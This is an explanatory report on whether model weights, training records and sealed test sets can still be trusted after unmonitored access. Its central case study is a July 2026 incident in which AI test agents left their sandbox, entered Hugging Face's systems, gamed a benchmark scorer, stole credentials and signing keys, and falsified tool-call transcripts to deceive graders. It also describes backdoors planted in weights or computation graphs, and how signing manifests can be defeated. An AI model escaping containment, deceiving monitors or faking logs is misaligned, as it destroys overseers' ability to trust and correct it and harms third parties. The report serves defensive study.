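# Integrity of model weights, training records and evaluation sets after unmonitored access

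## What unmonitored access can damage, and how a presumption works

Unmonitored access is a period in which a person or program could have read or changed a stored file and no reliable record shows what they did. It can follow a break-in, a badly configured server, an employee with a grudge, or an AI agent that acted outside its task. Whoever maintains the file then has to decide whether to keep trusting it. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for public download, faced that decision in July 2026 after an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of its infrastructure, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

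Ordinary software raises the same problem, but a programmer can at least read a suspicious program line by line. A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, hardly any of which mean anything on their own. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) attributes the difficulty of inspecting models to how they are made. Developers write a conventional program as explicit instructions, whereas a model learns its behaviour from patterns in its training data, so poisoned data may leave no obvious trace in the finished system.

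### Weights, records and sealed tests

The weights of a model are the numbers that set how strongly the nodes of its neural network connect. Training adjusts them repeatedly, and they do much to determine what the model puts out for a given input (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). When training ends, the developer freezes the weights, and nobody should change them after that. Every later claim about the model depends on those exact numbers, so a safety test from March describes the model that customers use in June only if the weights have not changed. The weights are also expensive to produce. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, puts the cost of training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) at hundreds of millions of dollars and calls the weights the end product of that investment.

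A training record consists of the lists of data used to train a model, the settings, the logs, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Engineers use it to trace the source of odd behaviour in a model. They can also use it to check the weights. Developers routinely log a model's validation loss (its error on examples kept out of training) at each checkpoint, and Banerjee and Aarne expect crude damage, such as random noise added to the weights, to stand out against that logged curve. If someone corrupts the record, the developer loses both the model's history and one way of checking the model.

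Test writers keep the questions and answers in a sealed evaluation set secret so that a high score shows ability rather than recall. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that ARC-AGI, FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and the SEAL Leaderboards all rely on private questions. It adds that secrecy requires everyone who handles the questions to follow the rules without error, and that it prevents outside researchers from reproducing the results.

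*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes two students who both score 92%, one by reasoning through every question and the other by having seen the answer key. Their scores are identical, so telling them apart requires knowing how the exam was run. For a sealed evaluation set, that means knowing who had access to it.

### Reading and writing

*Identifying and Protecting Assets Against Ransomware and Other Destructive Events* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates confidentiality, which concerns who may see information, from integrity, which concerns improper modification or destruction. An intruder who only reads data has breached its confidentiality but not its integrity. The two kinds of breach need quite different repairs, and which is worse depends on what was affected.

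Someone who can write to frozen weights can ruin them or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a backdoor can lie dormant through an evaluation and become active in use. *Model Manipulation*, a short guide from the American research organisation RAND, also warns of silent misbehaviour that is difficult to detect. Repair can still be very easy if the developer has a trusted copy, made before the access and kept where the intruder could not reach it. The developer deletes the suspect file and loads the copy, without having to find the backdoor or even know whether there was one. An altered answer key or log can be replaced in the same way.

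With training data, the timing of a repair matters. Restoring a poisoned data list repairs the list, but a model that has already trained on the poisoned version keeps what it learned. A small amount of poisoned data may be enough. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by researchers at the AI company Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents put a backdoor into models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A checkpoint saved at the end of such a run will match every later copy of itself and still carry the backdoor, so a trusted copy is only as good as the original was when the copy was made.

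Reading a file does not change it. A thief who copies the weights does the developer serious harm. *AI Security Priorities* warns that the thief could strip out the safeguards and redistribute an unconstrained version. But the developer's own copy still works as before, and the theft gives no reason to retrain it. RAND groups alteration, replacement and theft together as manipulation. That may be sensible for planning defences, but it is a poor guide to recovery, since restoring a backup undoes an alteration and does nothing about a theft.

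Read access can also help an intruder tamper with training data later. Banerjee and Aarne note that an insider who has studied a developer's data filters can craft poisoned examples to get past them. So a keeper who concludes that an intruder only read the training record still has some work to do before the next training run.

For a sealed test, the order of severity is reversed, because the damage done by reading it cannot be repaired. Reading can lead to contamination, which is a model's exposure to test material, in training or during the test, that can raise its score. *M-GATE* (2026), which describes a language benchmark with a private test set, says that contamination can sometimes be detected after the fact, but "it cannot be undone". Restoring the questions from a backup doesn't help, because they are the same questions that were exposed. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes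 an extreme case in which a model asked for one problem from the programming test HumanEval answers it and then writes out the next test problems in order.

Still, a test may work after someone has read it. Angulo and colleagues hold that prior access becomes contamination only when it lets a system reach the score by some route other than the ability being tested. A burglar who photographs the questions and never shows them to anyone has not raised any model's score. But the test's keeper cannot know whether the burglar shared the photographs, and cannot get them back.

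### Who has to prove what

Legal terms can describe what the keepers should assume in the meantime, and *Burden of Proof, Presumption and Argumentation* (2014) applies them to everyday argument as well as to the courts. A presumption is a proposition that everyone treats as true until somebody shows otherwise. The burden of proof is the duty to show otherwise, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is missing. A FutureLearn course summary of a 2008 article by Dare and Kingsbury gives the example of a criminal trial, where the law presumes that the accused is innocent and the prosecutor bears the burden of proof. If the prosecutor falls short, the presumption stands.

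The standard of proof sets how much evidence is enough. A law textbook from Lumen Learning calls it a measuring point for the quantity and quality of a party's evidence.

People who argue about a suspect model can easily misunderstand each other by confusing different kinds of burden. *A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* (2010) adopts a scheme from the legal theorists Prakken and Sartor. The burden of persuasion determines which party must prove a point to win, and to what standard, and once set it stays fixed for the whole trial. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence for an issue to be considered. There is also a tactical burden, which an advocate assesses by judging the risk of losing on an issue as things stand. In a dispute about AI, an outsider who says that a model is compromised might bear only the burden of production, and could meet it by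 showing, for example, that a stranger had write access for a weekend. The developer who wants to keep the model in service could then bear the burden of persuasion.

That last arrangement is a presumption of compromise, which treats an object as altered or exposed until someone shows otherwise. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) imposed one in December 2020, after intruders compromised the code of Orion, a network-monitoring product made by SolarWinds. CISA's *Emergency Directive 21-01* told federal agencies to treat every machine that Orion monitored as compromised, whether or not they had found a trace of intrusion on it, and to assume that the intruders had set up further ways to keep their access. The same list of orders, which the trade publication MSSP Alert reprinted, told agencies to rebuild those machines from trusted sources.

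CISA relaxed the rule within weeks. Its January 2021 guidance (CISA, 2021) covered agencies that had seen no evidence of follow-on activity and accepted the risk of running Orion. They were to rebuild or upgrade to at least a version that the National Security Agency had examined and found free of the known malicious code. But CISA never presumed that systems were clean. In May 2021, its *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory M365 Compromise* warned agencies not to assume they were safe merely because they had never used the affected versions, and said they should investigate and confirm it.

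### What a clean result is worth

If a check turns up nothing, the keepers might say "we found no evidence of tampering" or "we have evidence that nothing was tampered with". These sound alike but can mean very different things. Hugging Face used both kinds of wording in a single sentence of its July statement, which said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models and datasets, while its software supply chain (the container images and published packages) "was verified clean".

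"No evidence of tampering" means that a search found none, which is only as informative as the search was good. The stronger claim, that no tampering occurred, needs a test that a tampered object would fail. NIST's glossary entry *Integrity authentication* describes one such process, which gives assurance that data has not changed since someone created an authentication code or digital signature for it. This process cannot detect changes made before the code or signature was created.

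The distance between the two claims depends on the miss rate, the chance that a check reports nothing although the object was altered. Let *p* be the probability of tampering before the check and *m* the miss rate, and suppose for now that the check never accuses a clean object. A clean result can then come about in two ways. Either somebody altered the object and the check missed it, which has probability *pm*, or nobody altered it, which has probability 1 − *p*. The probability of tampering after a clean result is the share of missed alterations in that total:

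*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

Take *p* = 2%, purely as an illustration. The miss rates below are illustrative too.

| What the keepers have | Miss rate *m* | Probability of tampering after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| No logs, or logs that the intruder could edit | 1 | 2% |
| Test prompts that will probably never contain the trigger | 0.95 | 1.9% |
| A search that misses half of all alterations | 0.5 | 1.0% |
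| A digest that matches the trusted copy | 0.001 | 0.002% |

Without logs, the keepers can truthfully report that they found no evidence of tampering, but they have learned nothing about whether it happened. Logs that the intruder could have altered are no better. Angulo and colleagues argue that once an AI system has got past its isolation during a test run, the transcript is not reliable evidence of what happened in that run.

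If the keepers start with a 2% chance that something was altered, a search that catches half of all alterations and finds nothing lowers that chance only to about 1%. A second clean search with the same miss rate would lower it to about 0.5%, if its misses are independent of the first search's. Repeating the same search adds nothing, because it will miss whatever it missed before.

A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. The 0.001 in the table allows for human error, such as fingerprinting the wrong file or making the trusted copy too late. The chance that an altered file has the same fingerprint as the original is far smaller. A digest can't show whether someone read or stole a copy of the file, because neither changes the file. As a test for theft, it therefore has a miss rate of 1 and leaves the 2% unchanged.

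Real checks sometimes flag clean objects. If the search that misses half of alterations also raised a false alarm on 1% of clean files, at *p* = 2% only about half of its alarms would come from real tampering. An alarm from such a check is a reason to investigate further before anyone announces a compromise.

The weakest part of the calculation is *p*. We have very little experience from which to estimate how often an intruder with a weekend's access to model weights changes them, and a sceptic could put the figure at 20% as easily as 2%. The half-blind search lowers 20% only to 11%, so the two sides will still disagree after the check. A matching digest lowers it to 0.025%, and the disagreement hardly matters. Sometimes the keepers can't estimate *m* either. Angulo and colleagues designed a disclosure form for test scores that allows "unknown" as an entry, which seems better than a reassuring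 statement that no evidence was found. An entry of "unknown" still leaves the decision open, so a presumption agreed in advance is useful for settling who bears the doubt when nobody can estimate the probability.

### When to replace

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Multiplying the two gives a workable decision rule. The keepers should replace the object, or retest whatever depended on it, when *q* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *q* is the remaining probability that the object is bad, *L* is the loss from trusting a bad object, and *C* is the cost of replacing it.

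Suppose a developer kept its frozen weights and a sealed test on the same server, and a stranger had access to both. Before any search, there is a 2% chance that someone altered the weights and a 2% chance that someone read the test and passed it on. If a search that would miss half of such acts finds nothing, each chance falls to about 1%.

- Altered weights in service would cost $100 million, so the 1% amounts to an expected loss of $1 million. Loading the trusted copy and rerunning the acceptance tests costs $50,000. The developer should reload.
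- A leaked test would lead to a misjudged product decision costing $20 million, so the 1% amounts to $200,000. New questions from experts would cost $2 million. The developer should keep the test.

The probability is the same in both cases, and the decisions are opposite only because the ratio *C*/*L* differs. This ratio works as a numerical standard of proof. For the weights it is 0.05%, so to justify leaving them in place, the developer would need evidence that brings *q* below 0.05%. From a prior of 2%, that takes a check with a miss rate of about 2.5% or lower. For the test the ratio is 10%, and the 2% prior is already below that, so the test could stay in use even with no logs. In effect, the weights are presumed compromised and the test is not.

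Without a trusted copy, replacing the weights means training the model again at a cost of, say, $300 million, so under the rule the developer should accept a 1% chance of a backdoor. Even if tampering were certain, these figures would justify withdrawing the model but not retraining it. It makes more sense to buy a better check. A check that caught every alteration would be worth up to $1 million here, as long as the developer could act on the finding before the harm occurred. An offline copy made before the unmonitored access would have cost a tiny fraction of that.

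Whether files are kept or replaced depends heavily on whose losses *L* includes. If a backdoored model writes faulty code for a thousand customers, most of the damage falls on them, and a developer that counts only its own share will keep files that its customers would want replaced. This is a reason to let someone other than the keeper of the files set the presumption.

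## July 2026: test agents inside the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's production systems. Both companies then had to decide whether they could still trust test files, source code, credentials, servers, public models and the weights of the agents' models. They assumed some of these were compromised and cleared others. OpenAI's incident report contains no finding on whether anyone altered the agents' model weights.

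Hugging Face published a technical timeline on July 27, and OpenAI published its incident report on August 26. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an outside review of the agents' messages and transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

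The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a given software vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the tasks could not be solved as intended, and the agents looked for other ways to get a passing score.

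Hugging Face, working mostly from logs, inferred that the agents had come to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' written reasoning and reached a somewhat different view. They had an AI model classify 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it, and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' work. Both accounts suggest that the agents wanted things connected with the test. They had no evident use for a backdoor in a stranger's public model, so the starting probability of that kind of tampering seems low. The probability is higher for tampering with benchmark files, test software and the transcripts of the agents' own runs.

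### What the agents read

OpenAI lists these private files among those the agents read or copied:

- a 16 MB archive belonging to CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym
- a 731 MB CyberGym file from a user's account
- ten protected rows of a dataset for evaluating models
- a small number of rows from another private dataset
- four of Hugging Face's private source-code repositories, one of them with its full history of changes

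*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reprints Hugging Face's summary of its timeline. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym challenges and solutions. It said the only customer records the agents read were operational data about search queries. OpenAI doesn't name most of the datasets it describes, so outsiders can't match its list to Hugging Face's.

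Where the copies went matters as much to the maintainers of a sealed test as who first read them. One agent encrypted the 16 MB archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset on Hugging Face. Another committed rows from a private dataset to a public one. Strangers could have downloaded this material while it was up, and OpenAI does not report how long that was or whether anyone did. The 731 MB file was copied into OpenAI's research environment, which is a concern for a private benchmark file because OpenAI trains the models that such benchmarks measure. OpenAI does not say what happened to that copy.

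ExploitGym had a worse problem, which began before the agents got into Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up an unsanctioned message board on July 8, agents had worked out from published material how the benchmark generates its flags, which let them compute the correct flag for any task. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way, so they spent days looking for a way to hide the method. OpenAI ran no such check, and a computed flag would have passed without any disguise. The agents didn't have to open a secret file to do this, so anyone who checked only for unauthorised reads would have wrongly concluded that the answers were still safe.

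On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and removed it from its index of evaluations as a containment measure. The company doesn't say whether it discarded the July scores or considers the questions no longer usable. The benchmark does offer a rough way to detect leaked answers. In OpenAI's internal tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never received a correct answer from any model. Some of these may only be very hard, but if a later model suddenly submitted correct flags for dozens of them, a leak would be the first thing to suspect.

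### What the agents changed

OpenAI's test machines fetched their software from an internal package store, which held cached copies of outside packages and container images. A container image is a program bundled with everything it needs to run. Starting on July 9, an agent tried to replace a trusted CyberGym image in this cache with its own, and it succeeded. Any machine that later requested the trusted image by name could have received the agent's version. The agent was trying to get the target machine in its own test to run the substitute, which would have made the task easy.

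OpenAI confirmed the substitution and "found no evidence" that any other workload fetched or ran the false image. That finding would be strong if OpenAI had a complete record of requests to the cache, because any fetch would have left an entry. But OpenAI doesn't describe the records it used, and agents obtained administrator rights over the same store on July 13 and again on July 19. Wijk and colleagues provide some independent support. They followed a large group of agents that tried to get the store to serve modified test programs, and saw no attempt succeed up to July 13.

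OpenAI no longer needs to rely on that finding, because it eventually removed the package store from this part of its research systems. The value of test results from before the removal remains uncertain. On July 19, agents also took over the network endpoints of a live test container to which other agents were connecting. A score from that environment may reflect a test that was rewritten partway through.

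At Hugging Face, the agents modified a private source repository on July 13. They opened a draft pull request, which is a proposal to merge a change into the main code, and triggered an automatic workflow to run their own code. OpenAI reports that the change was not merged, released or deployed to production. This is easier to believe than the finding about the false image, because a merge leaves a trace in the repository's history and developers usually have older copies to compare it with. But the lack of a merge shows only that the main code was unaffected, so the machine that ran the workflow needs a separate check or a rebuild.

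### Which objects they rebuilt and which they cleared

| Object | What the agents are known to have done | What its keeper did |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's service credentials | Read and used them | Revoked and replaced them, and began replacing others as a precaution |
| Hugging Face's compromised servers | Ran their own code | Rebuilt them |
| Public models, datasets and Spaces (hosted apps) | Wrote to at least one public dataset repository | Left them in service on "no evidence of tampering" |
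| Hugging Face's published packages and container images | No known change | Left them in service as "verified clean" |
| OpenAI's package store | Substituted an image and gained administrator rights | Removed it from the research container service |
| OpenAI's compromised cluster, database and storage | Gained administrator rights over the cluster | Began a full rebuild |
| Weights of the research model's family | Nothing reported | Shut the models down and isolated the files |

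For credentials and servers, both companies in effect applied a presumption of compromise, which was an easy choice because both are cheap to replace.

Read access can also lead directly to a loss of integrity when it exposes credentials. On July 19, agents running on a different internal OpenAI model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package store. They used it to create new administrator credentials, which the store accepted as genuine. This did not require a hostile program already on the machine, so a scan for one would have found nothing. Similarly, if an intruder has read the key used to sign a list of model files, a valid signature no longer shows who approved the list.

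An object can be compromised again after it is rebuilt. On July 5, OpenAI found that its package store had been compromised. It took the store offline and brought up a rebuilt one on July 6, but agents were abusing the rebuilt store by July 8.

Hugging Face issued its two clearances on July 16, three days after it cut the agents off, and did not say how it reached either one. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether "verified clean" means that the company compared each package's digest with the one recorded at release or only that it scanned for known malicious code, which would miss much more.

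The clearance of public models and datasets is harder to assess. According to OpenAI, on July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, and shared them with other agents. A change made to a model with such a credential looks like an update by the model's owner, so a search of Hugging Face's servers for signs of intrusion would probably miss it. To catch it, the company would have had to review every change made from those accounts or compare the public files with digests recorded before July 10. It may well have done so, but the July statement doesn't mention either check.

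OpenAI's report also includes a detail that may conflict with the clearance. One workload "repurposed" a public dataset repository on Hugging Face to store private data it had taken. OpenAI doesn't say whether the repository belonged to somebody else or the agents had created it. If it was somebody else's, the agents did change a public dataset, though perhaps only by adding files.

In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach calls findings of this kind bounded, because someone could have had write access even if no unauthorised package shipped. He also thinks Hugging Face was right to be tentative in its first notice. By July 27 the company had better evidence and wrote more definitely that no customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected beyond the five datasets. OpenAI, which had its own agents' records, also describes no alteration of a public model.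 The conclusion is probably right, but it relies on two reconstructions and an absence of motive, and neither company has published a file-by-file comparison.

### What happened to the weights

OpenAI reported that by July 23 it had shut down all workloads using the research model's family and "locked down" the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and inference for the model and for others derived from it. On July 29 it shut down one more checkpoint of the same family, which had been receiving little traffic. The company moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the checkpoints' encryption keys. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model, which they could not query themselves.

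These steps limit who can run, read or copy the weights from now on, but they don't test whether the weights were changed during the incident. If someone had altered a checkpoint on July 12, OpenAI would now be protecting the altered version. The late discovery on July 29 also suggests that the company didn't start with a complete list of copies, which it would need both to restrict access and to check for changes.

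OpenAI does not say in its report whether anyone altered the weights, checkpoints or training data, or whether anyone checked. This is a little surprising, because the company does say it found no evidence of an effect on the confidentiality, integrity or accessibility of an outside storage provider's systems, beyond the use of one customer's account. It also says the incident did not affect its own customer data, product functionality or availability, but that statement does not cover research checkpoints.

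OpenAI does not report that any agent reached its weight storage, and perhaps none could. On July 19, however, agents had administrator rights over a cluster in its research environment and read 956 secrets from the service that holds its passwords and keys. Outsiders do not know whether any of those secrets gave access to the weight storage.

If OpenAI wanted to compare the weights with a trusted copy, it would need a copy made before the unmonitored access began. The intrusion at Hugging Face began in July, but according to OpenAI, agents first wrote a file to its own package store on April 20, and the first administrator access to the store was on June 26. A copy from July 1 would predate the Hugging Face intrusion but still fall inside the period of unmonitored access.

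Training creates a further problem that comparing files cannot solve. In May, agents were already using the package store as a message board during training runs. According to OpenAI, the research model was trained while this board and an unintended route to the internet were available. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If an agent succeeded by breaking into something or copying the answer, training strengthened that behaviour too.

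OpenAI reviewed its records and found examples, including an agent that had to recreate a software library but obtained the hidden original, copied it and received the reward. In one of the runs that contributed to the research model, agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly the same, but more serious ones, such as those passing on data the agents were not supposed to share, increased sharply. OpenAI adds that, in rare cases, agents learned to use improvised channels during the training of "some OpenAI models", so this was not limited to the research model.

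The training process itself made these changes, so nobody needed write access to the weight files. OpenAI has to rely on the training record to find out what changed, and it reports reviewing millions of runs using the agents' written reasoning. The influence could also spread to other models. OpenAI stopped work on the research model's derivatives, but Wijk and colleagues note that they had no remit to investigate whether the model would have fed into production models indirectly, for example by generating training data.

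### How far the logs can be trusted

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The first action took place at 02:28 UTC on July 9. The last took place at 14:14 on July 13, after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Hugging Face, most of the actions failed, so the total is a poor measure of the damage.

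The count also includes only what Hugging Face managed to recover. The main source was logs from an outside machine that the agents had taken over and used as a base. According to the summary that Schneier reprinted, Hugging Face retrieved "some" of that machine's logs and used an AI model to decipher most of the encrypted material. The agents had full control of the machine and could have deleted entries. They also had other routes, which might not have left any record there.

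A rough calculation suggests that the count of 17,600 actions is incomplete. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 agents took part in the attack, which works out to about 25 actions each. That seems low for agents whose transcripts often ran to millions of tokens. However, some agents joined only briefly and much of the agents' work was elsewhere, so the low average doesn't prove that actions are missing.

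Hugging Face matched the recovered logs against its own platform's records, which the agents would also have had to alter consistently if they had falsified the logs. The two companies' findings also agreed. OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. An invented or heavily edited log would be unlikely to produce this agreement, so it is good evidence that the recorded actions happened, but much weaker evidence that nothing else happened.

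The two reports of August 26 appear to disagree about whether the agents altered any logs. OpenAI says that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs, but that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate their tool-use records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. These transcripts show an agent running a command and getting a result, when something else actually ran or the result was made up. One agent appeared to run a command that should have printed the word "REAL", but the transcript recorded a different word that the agent had planted.

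The disagreement may be about what counts as altering a log. In the 96 transcripts, the logging system accurately recorded the false information it received. Many agents tried to change earlier entries, but the reviewers found no case in which one succeeded. OpenAI may also have been referring to a different set of logs, and the reviewers did not see its report before publication. A false entry misleads anyone who relies on the transcript, whether it was false from the start or changed later.

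All the falsified calls that the reviewers found were small, obvious tests. The reviewers concede that a skilful enough falsification might leave no trace in a transcript. They think it unlikely that this happened, because the gap between these tests and an undetectable forgery is large and they would have expected to see some intermediate attempts. This argument is reasonable for agents that developed their techniques openly on a shared message board. It would be stronger if the reviewers had searched the board thoroughly for announcements of a success, which they say they did not do.

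The reviewers worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. After the second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected, and on August 7 they submitted a full draft. Those transcripts turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, the reviewers used a larger set of transcripts and found the successful falsifications, which an earlier AI-run search for deception had missed. If they had stopped at the second draft, they would probably have reported in good faith that no tampering had succeeded.

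The final set was far more complete. The reviewers drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each to its author. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more, but could not trace the last one. They estimate that the set covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between July 7 and July 13.

The review had other limits. OpenAI supplied the data and could redact non-public information, but attested that the transcripts were unredacted. The reviewers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They had far too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and the reviewers could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

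For questions of integrity, the review's most serious limitation is the dates it covered. OpenAI set the review period as June 26 to July 13, and the reviewers saw almost nothing from before July 7. The agents gained their deepest known access to OpenAI's systems on July 19, six days after that period ended. The secrets they read that day included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and OpenAI does not say whether any agent used them. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its "key findings", but OpenAI does not specify which ones.

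The message board may also have been altered. OpenAI copied its contents on July 20, a day after agents obtained rights that would have made it fairly easy to edit or delete messages. Wijk and colleagues think a material alteration is unlikely because they saw agents try to change messages but never saw one succeed. However, they had no transcripts from July 19 to check. With regular trusted copies of the board, OpenAI could have compared versions to look for changes.

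## Checking weights against a trusted copy: signed files and Microsoft's ten-neuron edit

A developer can check whether a model file has changed by computing its digest, a short value, and comparing it with the one recorded before the unmonitored access. This doesn't require a second copy of the model. But if the old digest is stored beside the weights, an intruder who can change the weights can also replace the digest, and the two will still match. Developers guard against this by signing the list of digests.

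### How a signed manifest works

The functions that compute digests make it very hard to find two different files with the same digest, or to construct a file that produces a given digest (Gan and Ghodsi, *Sentry*, 2025). An intruder therefore can't keep adjusting an altered model until its digest matches the original's. A digital signature adds a record of who vouched for the file. The developer signs the file with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact file.

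A signed manifest puts the two together:

1. The developer computes a digest of every file that makes up the model. A large model usually comes as several weight files, called shards.
2. It writes the file names and digests into a list, along with the version of the model they belong to.
3. It signs the list with its private key.
4. Before anyone loads the model, a program called a verifier checks the signature on the list and stops if the signature is invalid.
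5. The verifier recomputes the digest of each file on disk. It refuses to load the model if a file is missing, if a digest differs, or if it finds a file that the list does not mention.

The check for unlisted files matters because software that loads a model may also read other files in the folder, including program code. The version in step 2 prevents someone from swapping in an older release whose signature is still valid.

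The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a model-signing specification so that developers and users can do all this in a standard way. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, note that the specification relies on software to check the signatures, which leaves open whether that software runs on a trustworthy machine. Gan and Ghodsi describe the layers of a model signature made with Sigstore, a widely used system for signing software. The innermost layer is the list of files and digests. An envelope around the list carries the signature, and an outer bundle adds the certificate or public key that a user needs to check it. Sigstore also ties each signature to a login identity and records it in a log that users consult during verification.

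In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a verifier of this kind on a model they had backdoored. They used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters. It includes a table of about 51 billion learned values and looks up entries in this table as it reads. The researchers changed only the six tensors (arrays of weights) that connect the table to the rest of the network. These hold 32.8 million weights, or 0.019% of the model.

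The edit was enough to create a working backdoor. On harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, the altered model complied 0.9% of the time without the trigger and 47.8% with it. On another benchmark, AdvBench, the trigger raised the rate from 0% to 64%. The backdoor was hard to notice in ordinary use. The altered model answered 84 of 100 factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original, a difference that could easily be chance.

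The verifier accepted the original model and rejected the altered one, flagging exactly the six tensors that the researchers had changed. A digest of a whole shard can show only that the file changed, so identifying the changed tensors requires a separate digest for each tensor or a clean copy for comparison. In a separate check, Fogel and colleagues hashed every tensor in the clean and altered files and found that the same six differed.

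The reported test used one clean model and one altered one. That would be weak evidence for a statistical detector, but it matters less here because the mathematics of digests makes a changed file almost certain to fail the check. The surrounding procedure can still go wrong, for example if someone leaves a file off the list. The test shows that the procedure worked on a very large model whose files had been changed, but it did not cover missing or added files.

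### What a matching digest leaves open

A matching digest cannot reveal what happened before somebody signed the file, a limit that Fogel and colleagues state for their own verifier. It therefore cannot detect bad behavior that a model learned in training, as in OpenAI's July incident, or tampering in weights that a developer first signed after discovering an intrusion.

An intruder with a stolen private key can sign a new manifest for altered weights, which will then pass verification. Agents in the July incident misused signing keys in much the same way. An intruder who controls the system that builds and signs models doesn't need to steal the key, because the system signs whatever it builds. A developer can limit both risks by keeping a copy of the digests somewhere that neither the key nor the build system gives access to. A forged manifest would have a valid signature, but its digests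 wouldn't match the copy. A log of signatures also helps if somebody reads it and notices an entry the developer didn't make.

There can also be a gap between checking a file and using it. The verifier reads the weights from disk and reports that they match. Later, the computer loads the weights into the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. Anyone who changes the weights in between gets an altered model into service even though the check passed. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. Spoczynski and Melara add that slow checks widen the gap, because operators save an old result and rely on it instead of checking again.

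Their own sample code shows how easy the mistake is to make. It reads a model file to compute the digest, then opens the file again to load the model, so someone could swap the file between the two reads. Unless the user supplies the signers' keys, the sample also reports success without comparing the digest with anything. The code is an abridged illustration, but if a developer copied it, an intruder could pass the check. A safer loader reads the file once, then checks and loads those same bytes.

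Requesting files by name creates a similar weakness, which was exploited with the false benchmark image in OpenAI's package store. If a machine had requested the trusted image by its digest, the false one would not have matched.

Checking at load time does not protect a model that is already running, because an attacker with access to the GPU's memory can change the weights there. An example command from Spoczynski and Melara narrows this gap by rechecking a running model every 30 seconds. However, an intruder with full control of the machine could replace the verifier with one that always reports a match. Gan and Ghodsi assume that whoever runs the check has a secure machine. After an intrusion, the keepers should therefore run the check on a computer that the intruder never had access to, with a public key that did not come from the compromised system.

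A manifest protects only the files it lists. A deployed model also needs a computation graph, which specifies the operations to perform with the weights and the order in which to perform them. Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), in *ShadowLogic*, put a backdoor into the graph without changing the learned weights. They used models saved in ONNX, a common format for moving models between systems. When the backdoor's trigger was present, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0% to 62% for Microsoft's Phi-3 mini and from 0% to 70% for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. Responses took about 1.2% longer, which hardly anyone would notice.

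In this case, a digest of the weights alone would match, but a digest of a file that contains the graph would not. Schulz and colleagues therefore recommend hashing or signing the full graph definition. They also propose a public registry of digests for trusted releases, so a company could check its copy against a record that an intruder in its own network could not edit.

Fogel and colleagues make the same point about lookup tables like the one in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Some designs allow a developer to store the table separately from the rest of the model, often where more people can write to it because it needs regular updates. A manifest that covered only the main network would miss a change to the table. Their own attack would have gone undetected if the manifest had covered only the table. In an earlier paper, the same group hid a backdoor in a chat template, the text that formats a conversation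 before the model processes it. A developer should list every file that can affect the model's output in the manifest, even if the file is small or seems unimportant.

### How long a recheck takes

Computing a digest requires reading every byte of the model, and for a long time the usual method was to process the file sequentially on a CPU. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with about 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds this way, depending on the hash function. That delay is tolerable once but annoying every time the model loads, and models now in use are often a hundred times larger.

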